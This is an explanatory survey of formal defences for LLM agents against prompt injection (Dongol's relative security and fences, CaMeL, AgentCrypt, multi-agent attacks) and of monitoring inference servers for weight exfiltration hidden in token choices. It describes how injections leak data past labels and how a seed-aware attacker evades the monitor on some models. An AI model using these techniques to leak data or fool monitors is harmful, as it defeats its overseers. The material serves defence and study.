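The calendar assistant passes because the attacker's input $a'$ to the reference agent can differ from $a$. The injection lets the attacker tell two calendars apart, but so would a genuine meeting request. The agent would fail if it also held a password reset code and an injection made it add the code to its reply, because no message makes the reference agent reveal the code. The idea comes from work on processors that guess what a program will do next and run ahead, where researchers ask whether the guessing leaks anything that running the program in order would not.

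Dongol uses a guessing game to explain how this definition can count an agent as secure even if it reveals an entire secret. Suppose the plan lets the attacker submit one guess and answers whether it equals a secret number, but an injection makes the real agent send the number itself. The real agent still counts as secure because, for any two possible numbers, the attacker could also tell them apart in the reference agent by guessing one of them. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rejects this agent because it requires $a'$ to depend only on $a$ and not on the secrets.

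Relative security limits only what an injection adds, so an agent can satisfy it even if the plan itself emails the user's medical records to strangers. Dongol therefore also proves an absolute limit. If the reference agent discloses no more than some stated information, such as the calendar, then a relatively secure real agent discloses no more than that either. An engineer can check the limit on the plan alone, without considering injections.

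### The leaky summariser and the fence

Dongol's first example is a mail assistant much like the one used here. Its plan is to read the user's account number, read an email and show the user a summary. The assistant also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. As before, the attacker tries to use the email to make the assistant send out the account number in a web address.

We can test this agent by running it twice with the same email, once with the account number 1111 and once with 2222. If the model obeys the email, the attacker's server receives a different address each time. The reference agent never fetches anything, so the attacker sees nothing in either run, with this email or any other. The tested agent is not relatively secure, because it can let the attacker tell the two runs apart and the reference agent cannot.

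The fenced version differs only in its monitor, which withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still output a request for the page, but the monitor blocks it. The attacker sees nothing for either account number, as with the reference agent.

The timing of the restriction matters. In another group of examples, the agent has a tool for sending messages, and the plan specifies when the monitor should lock it.

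| Order of the plan's steps | What an injected message can leak |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read the secret, lock (Late Fence) | The secret |
| Read the email, lock, read the secret (Middle Fence) | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Lock before reading the email (Early Fence) | Nothing |

In Late Fence, the model can act after the agent reads the secret but before the lock. Middle Fence protects that secret, but the agent may remember other secrets from an earlier session.

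The fence theorem generalises the fenced summariser. Suppose that when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection can call. Then the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan and however its model behaves, provided that each instruction the model obeys produces only one tool call and that the times at which it obeys follow a schedule set before the run starts. The theorem applies to runs that end, and to an attacker who sees the contents and order of the messages it receives but not their timing. The fence also satisfies the uniform version of the definition.

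The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. Whenever the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor blocks it with no visible effect, and the reference agent waits. At every other step the two agents do the same thing under the same monitor, so the attacker sees the same messages from both.

Each condition excludes something an attacker might try. A single call cannot change the agent's stored data, but a more elaborate injection could. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan reads a secret, reads an email and sends the email back to its author. An injected program overwrites the stored email with the secret, so the plan sends the secret to the author instead. Fencing other tools doesn't help, because the secret leaves in a call that was already in the plan. Running injected programs in a sandbox that discards their changes helps, provided the fence also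 blocks further reads.

Under the fixed schedule, the model can use secrets to decide what to put in a call but not when to make it, and it can't wait to see how the monitor responds. An attacker with full control of the model would have neither restriction, so the theorem covers somewhat less than full compromise. Because the monitor silently refuses every injected call, the extra freedom might not help the attacker, but Dongol leaves that case to future work.

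The fence must also cover every tool an injection can call. If the plan has to send a reply after reading the email, the engineer can either fence the sending tool, which blocks the reply, or leave it unfenced, in which case the theorem no longer covers injections that send messages.

An agent that works through a mailbox in a loop needs its tools back for each new message. If the model's context still holds an earlier hostile email when the tools are restored, the model can obey it. Dongol's remedy is to clear the context by starting a fresh session before restoring the tools. For loops that never end, the theorem also assumes that the model cannot keep obeying injections forever. All these results assume that the surrounding software behaves as the theory describes, for instance that every tool call goes through the monitor.

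### Twenty-five small agents

Dongol applies the definition to 25 small agents, each built to isolate one mechanism. Ten are secure, nine leak, and whether the other six are secure depends on what the attacker sees or how the model behaves. The table shows eight of the 25 agents.

| Case | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Race | The monitor permits one message; the injection uses it to send a reset code | Leaks |
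| Budget First | The plan uses its one message before reading the email | Secure against any injected message |
| Tool Approval | The user approves sending the next message, whatever it contains | Leaks |
| Call Approval | The user approves the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can time the agent's steps |
| Untagged Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads private notes and an email, then writes the reply | Leaks |
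| Tagged Dual LLM | As above, but the monitor blocks any reply based on private data | Secure, unless the attacker can see refused requests |
| Tagged Branch | The plan sends 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks |
| Spotlit Summariser | The agent marks untrusted text so that the model will ignore instructions in it | Leaks, unless the model honours the marks |

Untagged Dual LLM shows that Willison's Dual LLM pattern needs labels to prevent data leaks. An injection can't make the quarantined model call a tool, but it can make that model quote the user's private notes in a reply that the plan then sends. CaMeL-style labels prevent this, but in this case they also block the legitimate reply, because the quarantined model had access to the notes when it wrote it.

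Labels can also miss a leak. In Tagged Branch, the numbers 1 and 0 are both public, so the monitor allows either message. The attacker makes the quarantined model choose its answer based on the notes, and learns something about them from the number that arrives. According to Dongol, the property FIDES enforces also fails to rule out leaks through the choice of branch. CaMeL has a strict mode, intended to close this gap, that labels the conditions behind a decision as well as the data, but Dongol does not model it.

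Budget Race is relevant to the payment tool because a cap limits how much the assistant can spend but doesn't reserve that money for the user. If an attacker spends the allowance first, the user's own payment fails.

A verdict of "secure" often applies only to the attack in the example. The verdict on the calendar assistant, for instance, applies only to the instruction "send your calendar", whereas Budget First is secure against every injection that sends a message.

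Removing a permission can never raise the maximum loss, but it can make an agent that satisfied relative security fail it. Suppose a plan sends the attacker a secret by design, and an injection makes the agent leak the same secret by fetching a page. The agent satisfies relative security because the reference agent leaks the secret too. If an engineer then removes the sending tool, the reference agent stops leaking the secret but the injection still works, so the agent fails even though it discloses no more than before.

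Dongol checked the theory and all 25 cases in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. The work is about 31,600 lines long. Anthropic's Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, and Dongol compared the theorems in the paper with their Isabelle versions by hand. Machine checking makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but it can't show that the definitions match any agent that people use.

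### AgentCrypt: worst-case outputs and an ideal world

Another approach lets a compromised model send its output but encrypts it so that the wrong person can't read it. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, designed at J.P. Morgan for agents that query company databases. Every cell has a policy that defines who may read it. The tool that retrieves a cell encrypts the contents under that policy before the model receives them, and a separate service issues decryption keys to people according to their roles.

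In one example, a manager named Alice is entitled to see the salary of an employee named Aron. The agent confuses him with Aaron, who works for someone else, and retrieves the wrong record. Alice receives Aaron's salary encrypted for Aaron's manager, so she cannot read it and doesn't get the answer she wanted.

When a question requires the model to calculate with unencrypted data, AgentCrypt surrounds the model with a trusted wrapper that records which cells the model has read. The wrapper encrypts the output so that only someone with permission to read all of those cells can decrypt it. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. Which salary she gets would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. Because the model had to read Charlie's salary, she can't decrypt the answer.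 This kind of leak gets past the labels in Tagged Branch, but AgentCrypt blocks it by attaching the restrictions on everything the model has read to everything the model writes.

That rule would also prevent employees from seeing a company-wide average, so AgentCrypt allows approved tools to calculate particular statistics and attach a looser policy to the result. Those tools become part of the trusted computing base.

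Karthikeyan and colleagues define security by comparing two worlds. In the real world, the agent can reach the whole database $D$, and only the wrapper stands between it and the attacker. The attacker chooses the agent's input and also the random numbers that select the model's next words. In the ideal world, the attacker deals with a simulator, a program that imitates the agent but can obtain data only by asking a perfectly reliable gatekeeper for entry $i$. If $I$ is the set of entries that the attacker may see, the gatekeeper answers

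$$\mathcal{F}(i) = \begin{cases} D[i] & \text{if } i \in I \\ \bot & \text{if } i \notin I \end{cases}$$

where $\bot$ means that it returns nothing. The agent is secure if the attacker cannot tell which of the two worlds they are in. The simulator never had the forbidden entries, so nothing it produces can reveal them. If the real agent's behaviour looks the same to the attacker, it can't reveal them either.

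Karthikeyan and colleagues, like Dongol, judge an agent by comparing it with one that can't misbehave, which is how cryptographers often define security. Dongol takes the permitted disclosures from the plan, but in Karthikeyan and colleagues' system, AgentCrypt, someone must first set a policy for every cell. The system stops with an error if a cell has none.

Control over the random numbers is meant to represent complete control over what the model writes. Taken literally, it is a little weaker, because the attacker can choose only outputs the model could have produced by chance, and a model that always picks the most likely next word can produce only one output for a given input. The wrapper's protection doesn't seem to depend on this difference, since the wrapper encrypts whatever the model writes.

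The system kept data private in all 914 test scenarios, even though the agents often made mistakes. In 12 scenarios based on real data thefts, the agent never completed the task correctly, and nothing leaked. A design that does not rely on the model should get a perfect score, so the tests mainly show that the software works as intended. A permitted answer can still reveal something about the data behind it. For example, if a department has two employees, either can work out the other's salary from the average.

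### What the guarantees leave out

Dongol's definition covers only leaks. An agent can be relatively secure and still obey an injection that tells it to delete the user's mail or pay a false invoice, because those actions may tell the attacker nothing about the user's data. A fence that removes the deletion and payment tools would block both actions, but checking for relative security wouldn't show that the fence was missing. AgentCrypt likewise protects data privacy but doesn't prevent harmful actions.

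An attacker can also corrupt the content of an action that the plan allows. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. If the plan is fixed in advance, an injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can still change the email's text. The boss might read that the user is free at two o'clock, or that an important meeting has moved to another building. Labels help only if the policy blocks the agent from sending text from that calendar, which also prevents it from doing the task.

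Guarantees for single agents can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They hid an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the lead agent both kept to their plans. The lead agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner therefore read the hidden instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the data to an outsider.

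They conclude that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, every such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data. They propose passing instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels. They ran these tests without policies on tool calls, and a suitable policy might have stopped the email to the outsider.

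Dongol's results also exclude agents whose model chooses every call, because without a plan made before the agent reads untrusted content, there is no reference agent to compare with. Programming agents often work this way, since they can't know which file to change until they have read an error message. The results also exclude tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs, because the attacker could read the query before choosing the answer. For these agents and tools, engineers have to rely on limits that don't need a fixed plan, such as FIDES's checks on what the model has read, AgentCrypt's encryption of what it writes, or a cap on what it can spend.

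## Limits on what a compromised inference server can leak

A company that sells access to a language model keeps the weights on an inference server, the machine that runs the model and generates its replies. The company can cap traffic on most of the routes a compromised server could use to send out the weights, and Anthropic has announced limits of this kind on data leaving its systems. But the company can't close the route that carries replies, because customers pay for them. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, study how to monitor that route for hidden data. They build on a verification scheme from November 2025 that quantifies how much hidden data the replies can carry.

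A compromised inference server can leak a model's weights through steganography, which means hiding a message inside another that looks ordinary. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at many points several tokens would read equally well. The server can encode the weights in its choices among them. An accomplice who looks like any other customer then collects the replies and recovers the data.

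In the terms used for the mail assistant, the server's interface is the text of its replies, and the harm is how much of the weights the accomplice recovers.

### The security game

Cryptographers often state a security claim as a game that an attacker should almost never win. In the 2025 scheme, the attacker and the accomplice can agree on anything beforehand. The game then draws a random seed and a random string of $n$ bits, which stands for the weights. The attacker sees both and writes a reply. A checking program, the warden, compares the reply with the seed, and the attacker loses if the warden flags it. Otherwise, the accomplice reads the reply and tries to reproduce the string, and the attacker wins only if every bit is right.

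A random $n$-bit string can stand for the weights because nobody can compress it, and a blind guess succeeds with probability only $2^{-n}$. The warden is secure with parameters $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ if, for every seed, it flags an honest reply with probability at most $\alpha$, and if no attacker wins with probability above $2^{-n}+\varepsilon$. The condition on honest replies rules out a warden that flags everything, which would leave the company without a service to sell.

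The warden in the game corresponds to a verification server that the company isolates from the inference server. A gateway between the inference server and the customers logs every prompt, reply and seed. The verification server re-runs a random sample of the logged replies on a trusted copy of the model, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

The scheme assumes that the verification server runs its code correctly, that the log is complete and nobody can alter it, and that the attacker can't predict which replies the verification server will select. It also assumes that every outgoing reply answers a logged prompt and that the attacker has no other way to signal, such as varying the delay before each reply. The threat model lets outside users choose seeds, which contradicts the theorems' assumption that the attacker can neither choose nor influence them. The theorems need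 this assumption because an attacker who controls the seeds could communicate through replies that pass every check.

### Why honest runs differ slightly

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the server picks the next token partly at random, favouring high scores. The server generates its random numbers from a starting number called the seed. In one common method, it adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Two servers with the same model, text and seed should therefore pick the same token every time.

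Running the same model twice on the same input may not produce exactly the same numbers, because computers round as they add, and the result depends on the order. Standard double-precision arithmetic gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A graphics processor may add in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, a tiny difference can also change which parts process the token. If two candidate tokens have totals of 7.4132 and 7.4131, rounding can change which one ranks higher.

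The scheme's designers measured this by sending OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and comparing runs that had produced identical text up to some point. At about 95% of these points, every run produced the same next token. At the rest, the runs nearly always split between two tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B on the designers' own machine, the runs agreed at 99.8% of points. *DiFR*, a companion paper about checking that a provider runs a model correctly, also reports that harmless numerical noise makes repeat runs differ, while a shared seed tightly restricts the valid outputs.

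The verification server feeds the logged prompt and reply through the model in a single pass, which yields the scores at every position given the text the customer received. It then works out which token the seed should have produced at each position. The server doesn't regenerate the reply, because after one mismatch the two texts would diverge and comparing them would be pointless.

### How the remaining freedom limits hidden data

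Honest runs occasionally differ, so the warden has to tolerate some mismatches, and the attacker can hide information only within that tolerance. If honest runs always matched exactly, any different token would expose the attacker, and the replies could carry no hidden information.

For each token $i$ at position $t$, the verification server estimates the fixed-seed sampling likelihood, $\mathrm{FSSL}_t(i)$. This is the probability that an honest server with that seed would have produced the token, given ordinary numerical noise. The permitted tokens are those at or above a threshold $\tau$:

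$$A_t(\tau) = \{\, i : \mathrm{FSSL}_t(i) \ge \tau \,\}$$

A choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a reply that passes the check can carry at most

$$C = \sum_t \log_2 |A_t(\tau)|$$

bits of hidden data. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, and the warden would permit two tokens at two of the positions and only one at the other 98. The reply can carry two bits. If the attacker could use any of 131,072 tokens at every position, each token could carry 17 bits and the reply 1,700.

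An accomplice gains little by asking for text that looks unpredictable. Even if the prompt asks for a list of random numbers, the seed determines which numbers an honest server would return, apart from the occasional near-tie between tokens.

The likelihood estimates are imperfect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score. The designers therefore added a second check, based on the token's rank in the model's scores before random numbers are added. A token that passes the likelihood test is "safe", one that fails it but ranks near the top is "suspicious", and one that fails both tests is "dangerous". With a rank cut-off of 8, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

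### What the three theorems assume

The most general theorem gives the attacker the most. Both the attacker and the accomplice know the seed, and both know how likely an honest server is to produce each reply. The theorem needs only the trust assumptions already described. If the warden accepts at most $2^C$ different replies to a given prompt and seed, the accomplice can receive at most $2^C$ different messages and so make at most $2^C$ different guesses. The string is random, which gives

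$$\Pr[\text{the accomplice recovers all } n \text{ bits}] \le 2^{C-n}$$

An attacker who needs to steal 30 bits but can send out only 10 has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of success. This limit holds however the attacker encodes the data. The scheme's designers believe a skilled attacker could come close to it.

Two theorems set tighter limits when the accomplice doesn't know the seed and so can't tell which tokens the attacker was free to choose. Both require each token's random number to depend on the text so far through a cryptographic hash function, whose output nobody can predict without computing it. In the stricter design, a trusted system holds the key to the random numbers and releases the next one only after the server has committed to the current token. The seed must also be longer than the reply. The server then can't search ahead for replies that offer many free choices.

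That design requires a message to the trusted system for every token. The remaining theorem avoids this by letting the server compute random numbers itself, but it assumes the server can try only a limited number of them, roughly proportional to the length of the reply. The company can enforce this limit by requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed. If a fraction $p$ of positions have $q$ permitted tokens each and the rest have only one, the attacker can hide at most slightly more than $p\log_2 q$ bits per token. With two choices at 2% of positions, the limit is just over 0.02 bits per token.

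### Two hundred days instead of one

The designers tested the check on four open-weight models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it left less than 0.5% of the traffic's maximum capacity usable for hidden data and marked about 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the check slightly less effective.

For a model of size $S$ and daily traffic $V$, of which a fraction $f$ can carry hidden data, the theft takes

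$$\text{days} = \frac{S}{fV}$$

If the service sends 1,000 GB a day and all of it could carry weights, an attacker needs one day to send out a 1 TB (1,000 GB) model. If only 0.5% of the traffic could carry weights, the attacker can send 5 GB a day and needs 200 days, or 50 days if they would accept a copy compressed to a quarter of the size. Doubling the traffic would halve these times.

The one-day figure makes the scheme look better than it is, because replies packed with that much data would be gibberish and a far simpler filter would catch them. The theorem holds for any attacker, but the 0.5% comes from counting permitted tokens in honest runs. The accomplice writes the prompts, and some prompts may produce many more near-ties than others. The designers call it an open question how much more data a carefully chosen prompt could leak. The real leak could also be smaller than the theorem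 allows, because the theorem assumes the accomplice knows the model's probabilities, and a real one might not.

Slowing the theft helps because the attacker must keep control of the server the whole time. A theft that takes one day can finish before anyone reads a log, but an attacker who needs 200 days has to survive software updates and security reviews, and the company may replace the model before the theft is complete. If the company finds the intruder after 30 days, at most 150 GB has leaked, or 15% of the model. The maximum loss is the leak rate multiplied by the detection time, the same calculation used for the mail assistant's payment tool. Whether to prepare for such a persistent intruder depends on which attackers the company expects, which the security levels SL1 to SL5 classify.

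A limit of 5 GB a day on outgoing data does not usefully delay the theft of small secrets. An attacker who had already copied an encrypted backup of the model would only need to send out its key, which might be 256 bits long.

The scheme also may not detect hidden data until after it has been sent. The company can hold each reply until it passes the check and generate a new one if it fails, or it can send replies immediately and check a sample later. With sampling, the server can exceed the limit in any unchecked reply, but this is hard to exploit because the weights are so large. A 500-token reply at 17 bits per token holds about 1 kilobyte, so the attacker would need nearly a billion such replies to move 1 TB. If the company checked one reply in 10,000, it would examine about 94,000 of them. Even if only 1% of all replies contained hidden data, a random sample of 460 replies would have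 a 99% chance of including at least one that did.

### Adding up weak evidence across replies

At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, OpenAI would have about 10 million false alarms to deal with each day. This assumes one token per word and uses chief executive Sam Altman's February 2024 statement that ChatGPT was producing about 100 billion words a day. The 2025 scheme leaves open how to combine the scores of many tokens into a decision. A patient attacker can exploit this by leaving very little evidence in each reply.

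Testing more replies raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company runs a test with a 1% false-alarm rate on each of 500 independent replies, it has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. The company could correct for a fixed number of tests, but a monitoring system has no planned end. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use an e-process, which remains valid however long the monitoring lasts.

An e-process is a running score that is never negative. If a stated hypothesis is true, the score's expected value is at most 1 whenever the observer stops. Here the hypothesis is that certain kinds of mismatches occur no more often than on an honest server. The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets that the server is dishonest. If the server is honest, the gambler's odds are fair or worse, so the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich.

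After each complete reply, the monitor updates the score:

$$M_J = M_{J-1}\bigl(1+\lambda_J\,(A_J - q)\bigr)$$

$A_J$ is 1 if reply $J$ contains this kind of mismatch, and 0 otherwise. The number $q$ is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest replies contain one. The bet size $\lambda_J$ depends only on earlier replies and is zero unless they contained more mismatches than expected at rate $q$.

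With invented values of $q = 0.1$ and a fixed bet of 4, a reply with a mismatch multiplies the score by 4.6, and one without multiplies it by 0.6. If honest replies contain a mismatch 10% of the time, the average factor is $0.1 \times 4.6 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 1$, so the score does not grow on average. If an attack puts a mismatch in every second reply, the score grows by a factor of 2.76 every two replies and passes 200 within 12 replies.

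The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches $1/\alpha$. A theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 limits the chance that this ever happens on an honest server, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add the chance $\gamma$ that their estimates of the honest rates were too low:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{honest}}\left[\sup_{J \ge 1} M_J \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right] \le \alpha + \gamma$$

The symbol $\sup$ stands for the highest value the score reaches over unlimited time. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set to 0.005 each, the alarm sounds when the score reaches 200, and the chance of even one false alarm is at most 1%. This bound holds only if the company estimated the honest rates while the server was uncompromised and the prompts, model and serving software have not changed since.

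Between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained a mismatch, depending on the model, so the monitor needs a more informative event than the presence of a mismatch. Honest mismatches mostly occur where the two leading tokens were almost tied, so a mismatch where the seed's choice had a clear lead is stronger evidence. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues define seven events, each requiring a wider lead than the one before, score each separately, and average the seven scores to get the monitor's overall score.

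The monitor was tested on four models, with prompts from a collection of real conversations, against two kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know the seed, so it deviates without knowing which token the verification server expects. The second knows the seed and deviates only where an honest server might plausibly have done the same, at three settings that trade speed for stealth. For each setting, 1,000 sequences of 250 replies were drawn from the same pool of 250.

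| Model | Attacker without the seed: median replies before alarm | Attacker with the seed, slowest setting: sequences caught | Middle setting | Fastest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In every sequence, the monitor caught the attacker who lacked the seed, and it never raised a false alarm. The 1% limit is based on the proof. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be, because all the honest sequences for a model reuse the same 250 replies.

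For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested a rule that raised an alarm at the first token the 2025 scheme would mark as dangerous. It never caught the attacker without the seed, whose tokens all ranked near the top and so counted only as suspicious. It also raised an alarm on nearly every honest sequence, because an honest server occasionally draws a low-ranked token, and a mismatch there counts as dangerous. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker sent an estimated 0.12 bits per token, more than the roughly 0.08 that a 0.5% limit allows. To enforce that limit at these settings, a company would have to act on suspicious tokens too.

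Under full compromise, an attacker with the seed is more relevant than one without it, because an ordinary inference server picks the tokens itself and therefore has the seed. Keeping the seed from an attacker who controls the server requires moving token selection to an isolated component. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat the attacker with the seed as a stress test, and do not assume that the seed would stay secret if the whole server were compromised.

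Against that attacker, detection depends heavily on the model. The monitor caught every sequence on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030. Honest mismatches where the leading token was well ahead were more common in both mixture-of-experts models tested, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which makes an attacker's mismatches harder to distinguish. Because they tested only four models, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not claim that the architecture is the cause.

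An attacker leaking 0.030 bits per token would use about 0.2% of the maximum capacity and would need roughly 500 days to leak the 1 TB model in the earlier example. Leaking a 256-bit key would take about 30 replies of the average length in the test, and the monitor had raised no alarm after 250 replies. Both tested attacks need an accomplice who receives the model's token probabilities along with the text, and some commercial services do not provide those probabilities. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues expect that an attacker could leak data without them, but at a lower rate.

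## The case that unrealistic threat models misdirect defence

Few attackers could control an inference server for 200 days or dictate every word that a mail assistant's model writes. Since at least 2018, critics within the field have complained that machine learning security research focuses on attackers that almost no company will face. They argue that it assumes access real attackers lack, analyses the model in isolation from the system around it, and takes effort away from defences against likelier attacks.

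Most of these critics were writing about attacks on classifiers, often white-box ones, and not about full compromise. Their claims may therefore be right about that research but wrong about designs that confine a compromised component.

### Access that real attackers lack

In 2018 most papers on defending image classifiers used similar rules, under which the attacker receives a picture they did not choose and may change it only slightly, often too little for a person to notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) called these "toy games" with no connection to a specific security problem. It asked researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one realistic example that fits it. One of the paper's examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past software that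 recognises the footage. The viewers want the stream to get through and will accept a cropped picture, or one filmed off a television screen, so a defence that stops only invisible changes would not stop it.

The usual rules make the attacker too weak by allowing only tiny changes to a model's input. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar view after examining deployed systems with millions of users. It found that most of the attackers who mattered could not make such tiny changes, and that nothing required an attacker to keep changes tiny.

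Later critics focused on how the assumed attacker is too strong. Many white-box attacks use gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the model's output, and therefore which change would do the most damage. Computing them exactly requires the model's parameters. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found no real cases of such attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They then obtained data from a security company that detects phishing pages, which imitate genuine sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the company's detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks.

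This sample could not settle whether real attackers compute gradients, because it included only pages the detector was unsure about and so left out any page that fooled it completely. Apruzzese and colleagues return to the question at the end of their slides for the paper and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work on AI systems about what outsiders could reach. It compares their answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack, including poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and model stealing (copying a model by querying it). Companies generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access. Researchers had often assumed that attackers could make more queries, or control a larger share of the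 training data, than companies allowed. But the conditions for all six attacks did occur in practice, so the survey supports criticism of how much access researchers assume, but not of the kinds of attack they study. The survey left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to agents.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine a published attack in which a doctor or nurse wants to open a patient's record without good reason, and makes other requests as cover so that the hospital's detection model won't flag it. The attack assumes that this person knows the model's parameters and some or all of the access log. With the whole log, the attacker hid the target request 77% of the time and the covering requests every time. With part of the log, the rates fell to 70% and 25%. The partial log still contained about 24,700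 requests a week, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 from their own work. The attacker would probably need help from IT staff, and Eykholt and colleagues point out that a dishonest IT worker could bypass the detector altogether.

All this evidence dates from 2024 or earlier and mostly concerns classifiers, but researchers still make the same complaint. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to software that detects intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and have no ordinary way to query it, so the paper considers simple, blind changes to the traffic the most practical attack. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks without access to a model's weights are less effective against commercial cloud services than research papers had suggested.

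Defenders may, however, have missed attacks that did happen. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with companies, found that security engineers mostly lacked the ability to detect attacks on machine-learning systems. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), such attacks are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. These attacks do not necessarily use gradients.

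Attackers may also have had no reason to use gradients yet. If decades-old tricks still get a phishing page past the detector, computing gradients is a waste of time, but that could change once the company blocks those tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out more powerful attackers in future. Attackers can also find a model's weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. The paper assumes that this search otherwise works much like its gradient attack.

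Overstating the attacker's access does not make a risk bound false, because the bound also covers weaker attackers. The objection to overstated access is stronger when a defence fails the test, because a white-box attack that breaks a defence does not show that it is useless against attackers who have to guess how the system works. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. An engineer who accepts nothing less than a bound under full compromise could discard useful defences such as spotlighting, which gives no such bound but might still stop an attacker who has never heard of it.

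### The model without its surroundings

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers treat the model in isolation because they commonly test defences against an attacker who knows the defence and can query the model without limit. Researchers then look for protection in the model itself. All 31 defences against evasion (inputs that make a model give a wrong answer) in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, either filter out hostile inputs or try to improve the model's performance on them. This approach neglects ordinary security measures. For example, a company could easily notice an attacker who has to send many odd-looking queries before finding one that works, and cut them off.

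Facebook's spam detection system, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, shows how much an analysis of the model alone leaves out. Each of the system's several layers combined machine learning with other methods, and the first layers were meant to block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries. Few events reached the last layer, where deep learning was most useful. The system also did not respond at once, so a spammer could not easily tell which change had worked.

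The surrounding system can also introduce weaknesses. Evtimov and colleagues often found the fault in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next would process data outside the range it could handle. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this. However, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's parameters. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system stop responding after several bad inputs.

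Some defences of that sort remember past queries and reject new ones that look too similar, to stop an attacker from gradually finding an input that works. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) argues that these defences are not yet secure, even against attackers who can only send queries.

Containment designs largely address the complaint about isolation, because their designers assume the attacker controls the model and examine what the rest of the system would still allow. At the hospital, an analyst would assume that the dishonest IT worker controls the detector and ask which records that person could still open. If the records system lets staff open only the files of patients they are treating, and the IT worker cannot change that rule, losing the detector does much less harm. Evtimov and colleagues similarly describe systems security as a way to build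 secure systems even though some components are insecure.

A containment analysis can also count the benefit of detection, since noticing a theft sooner lowers the maximum loss. But an analyst can still put the boundary in the wrong place. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and the attack succeeded by travelling in a request from one agent to another.

### Effort taken from likelier attacks

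In July 2022 an employee of Sophos, a security company, wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not its primary concern. Konstantin Berlin, the company's head of AI, explained that many attacks that were more common already got past detectors, and asked, "why prioritize this one?" Apruzzese and colleagues quote him to show that both sides base their decisions on cost. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and defenders prioritise the most likely attacks.

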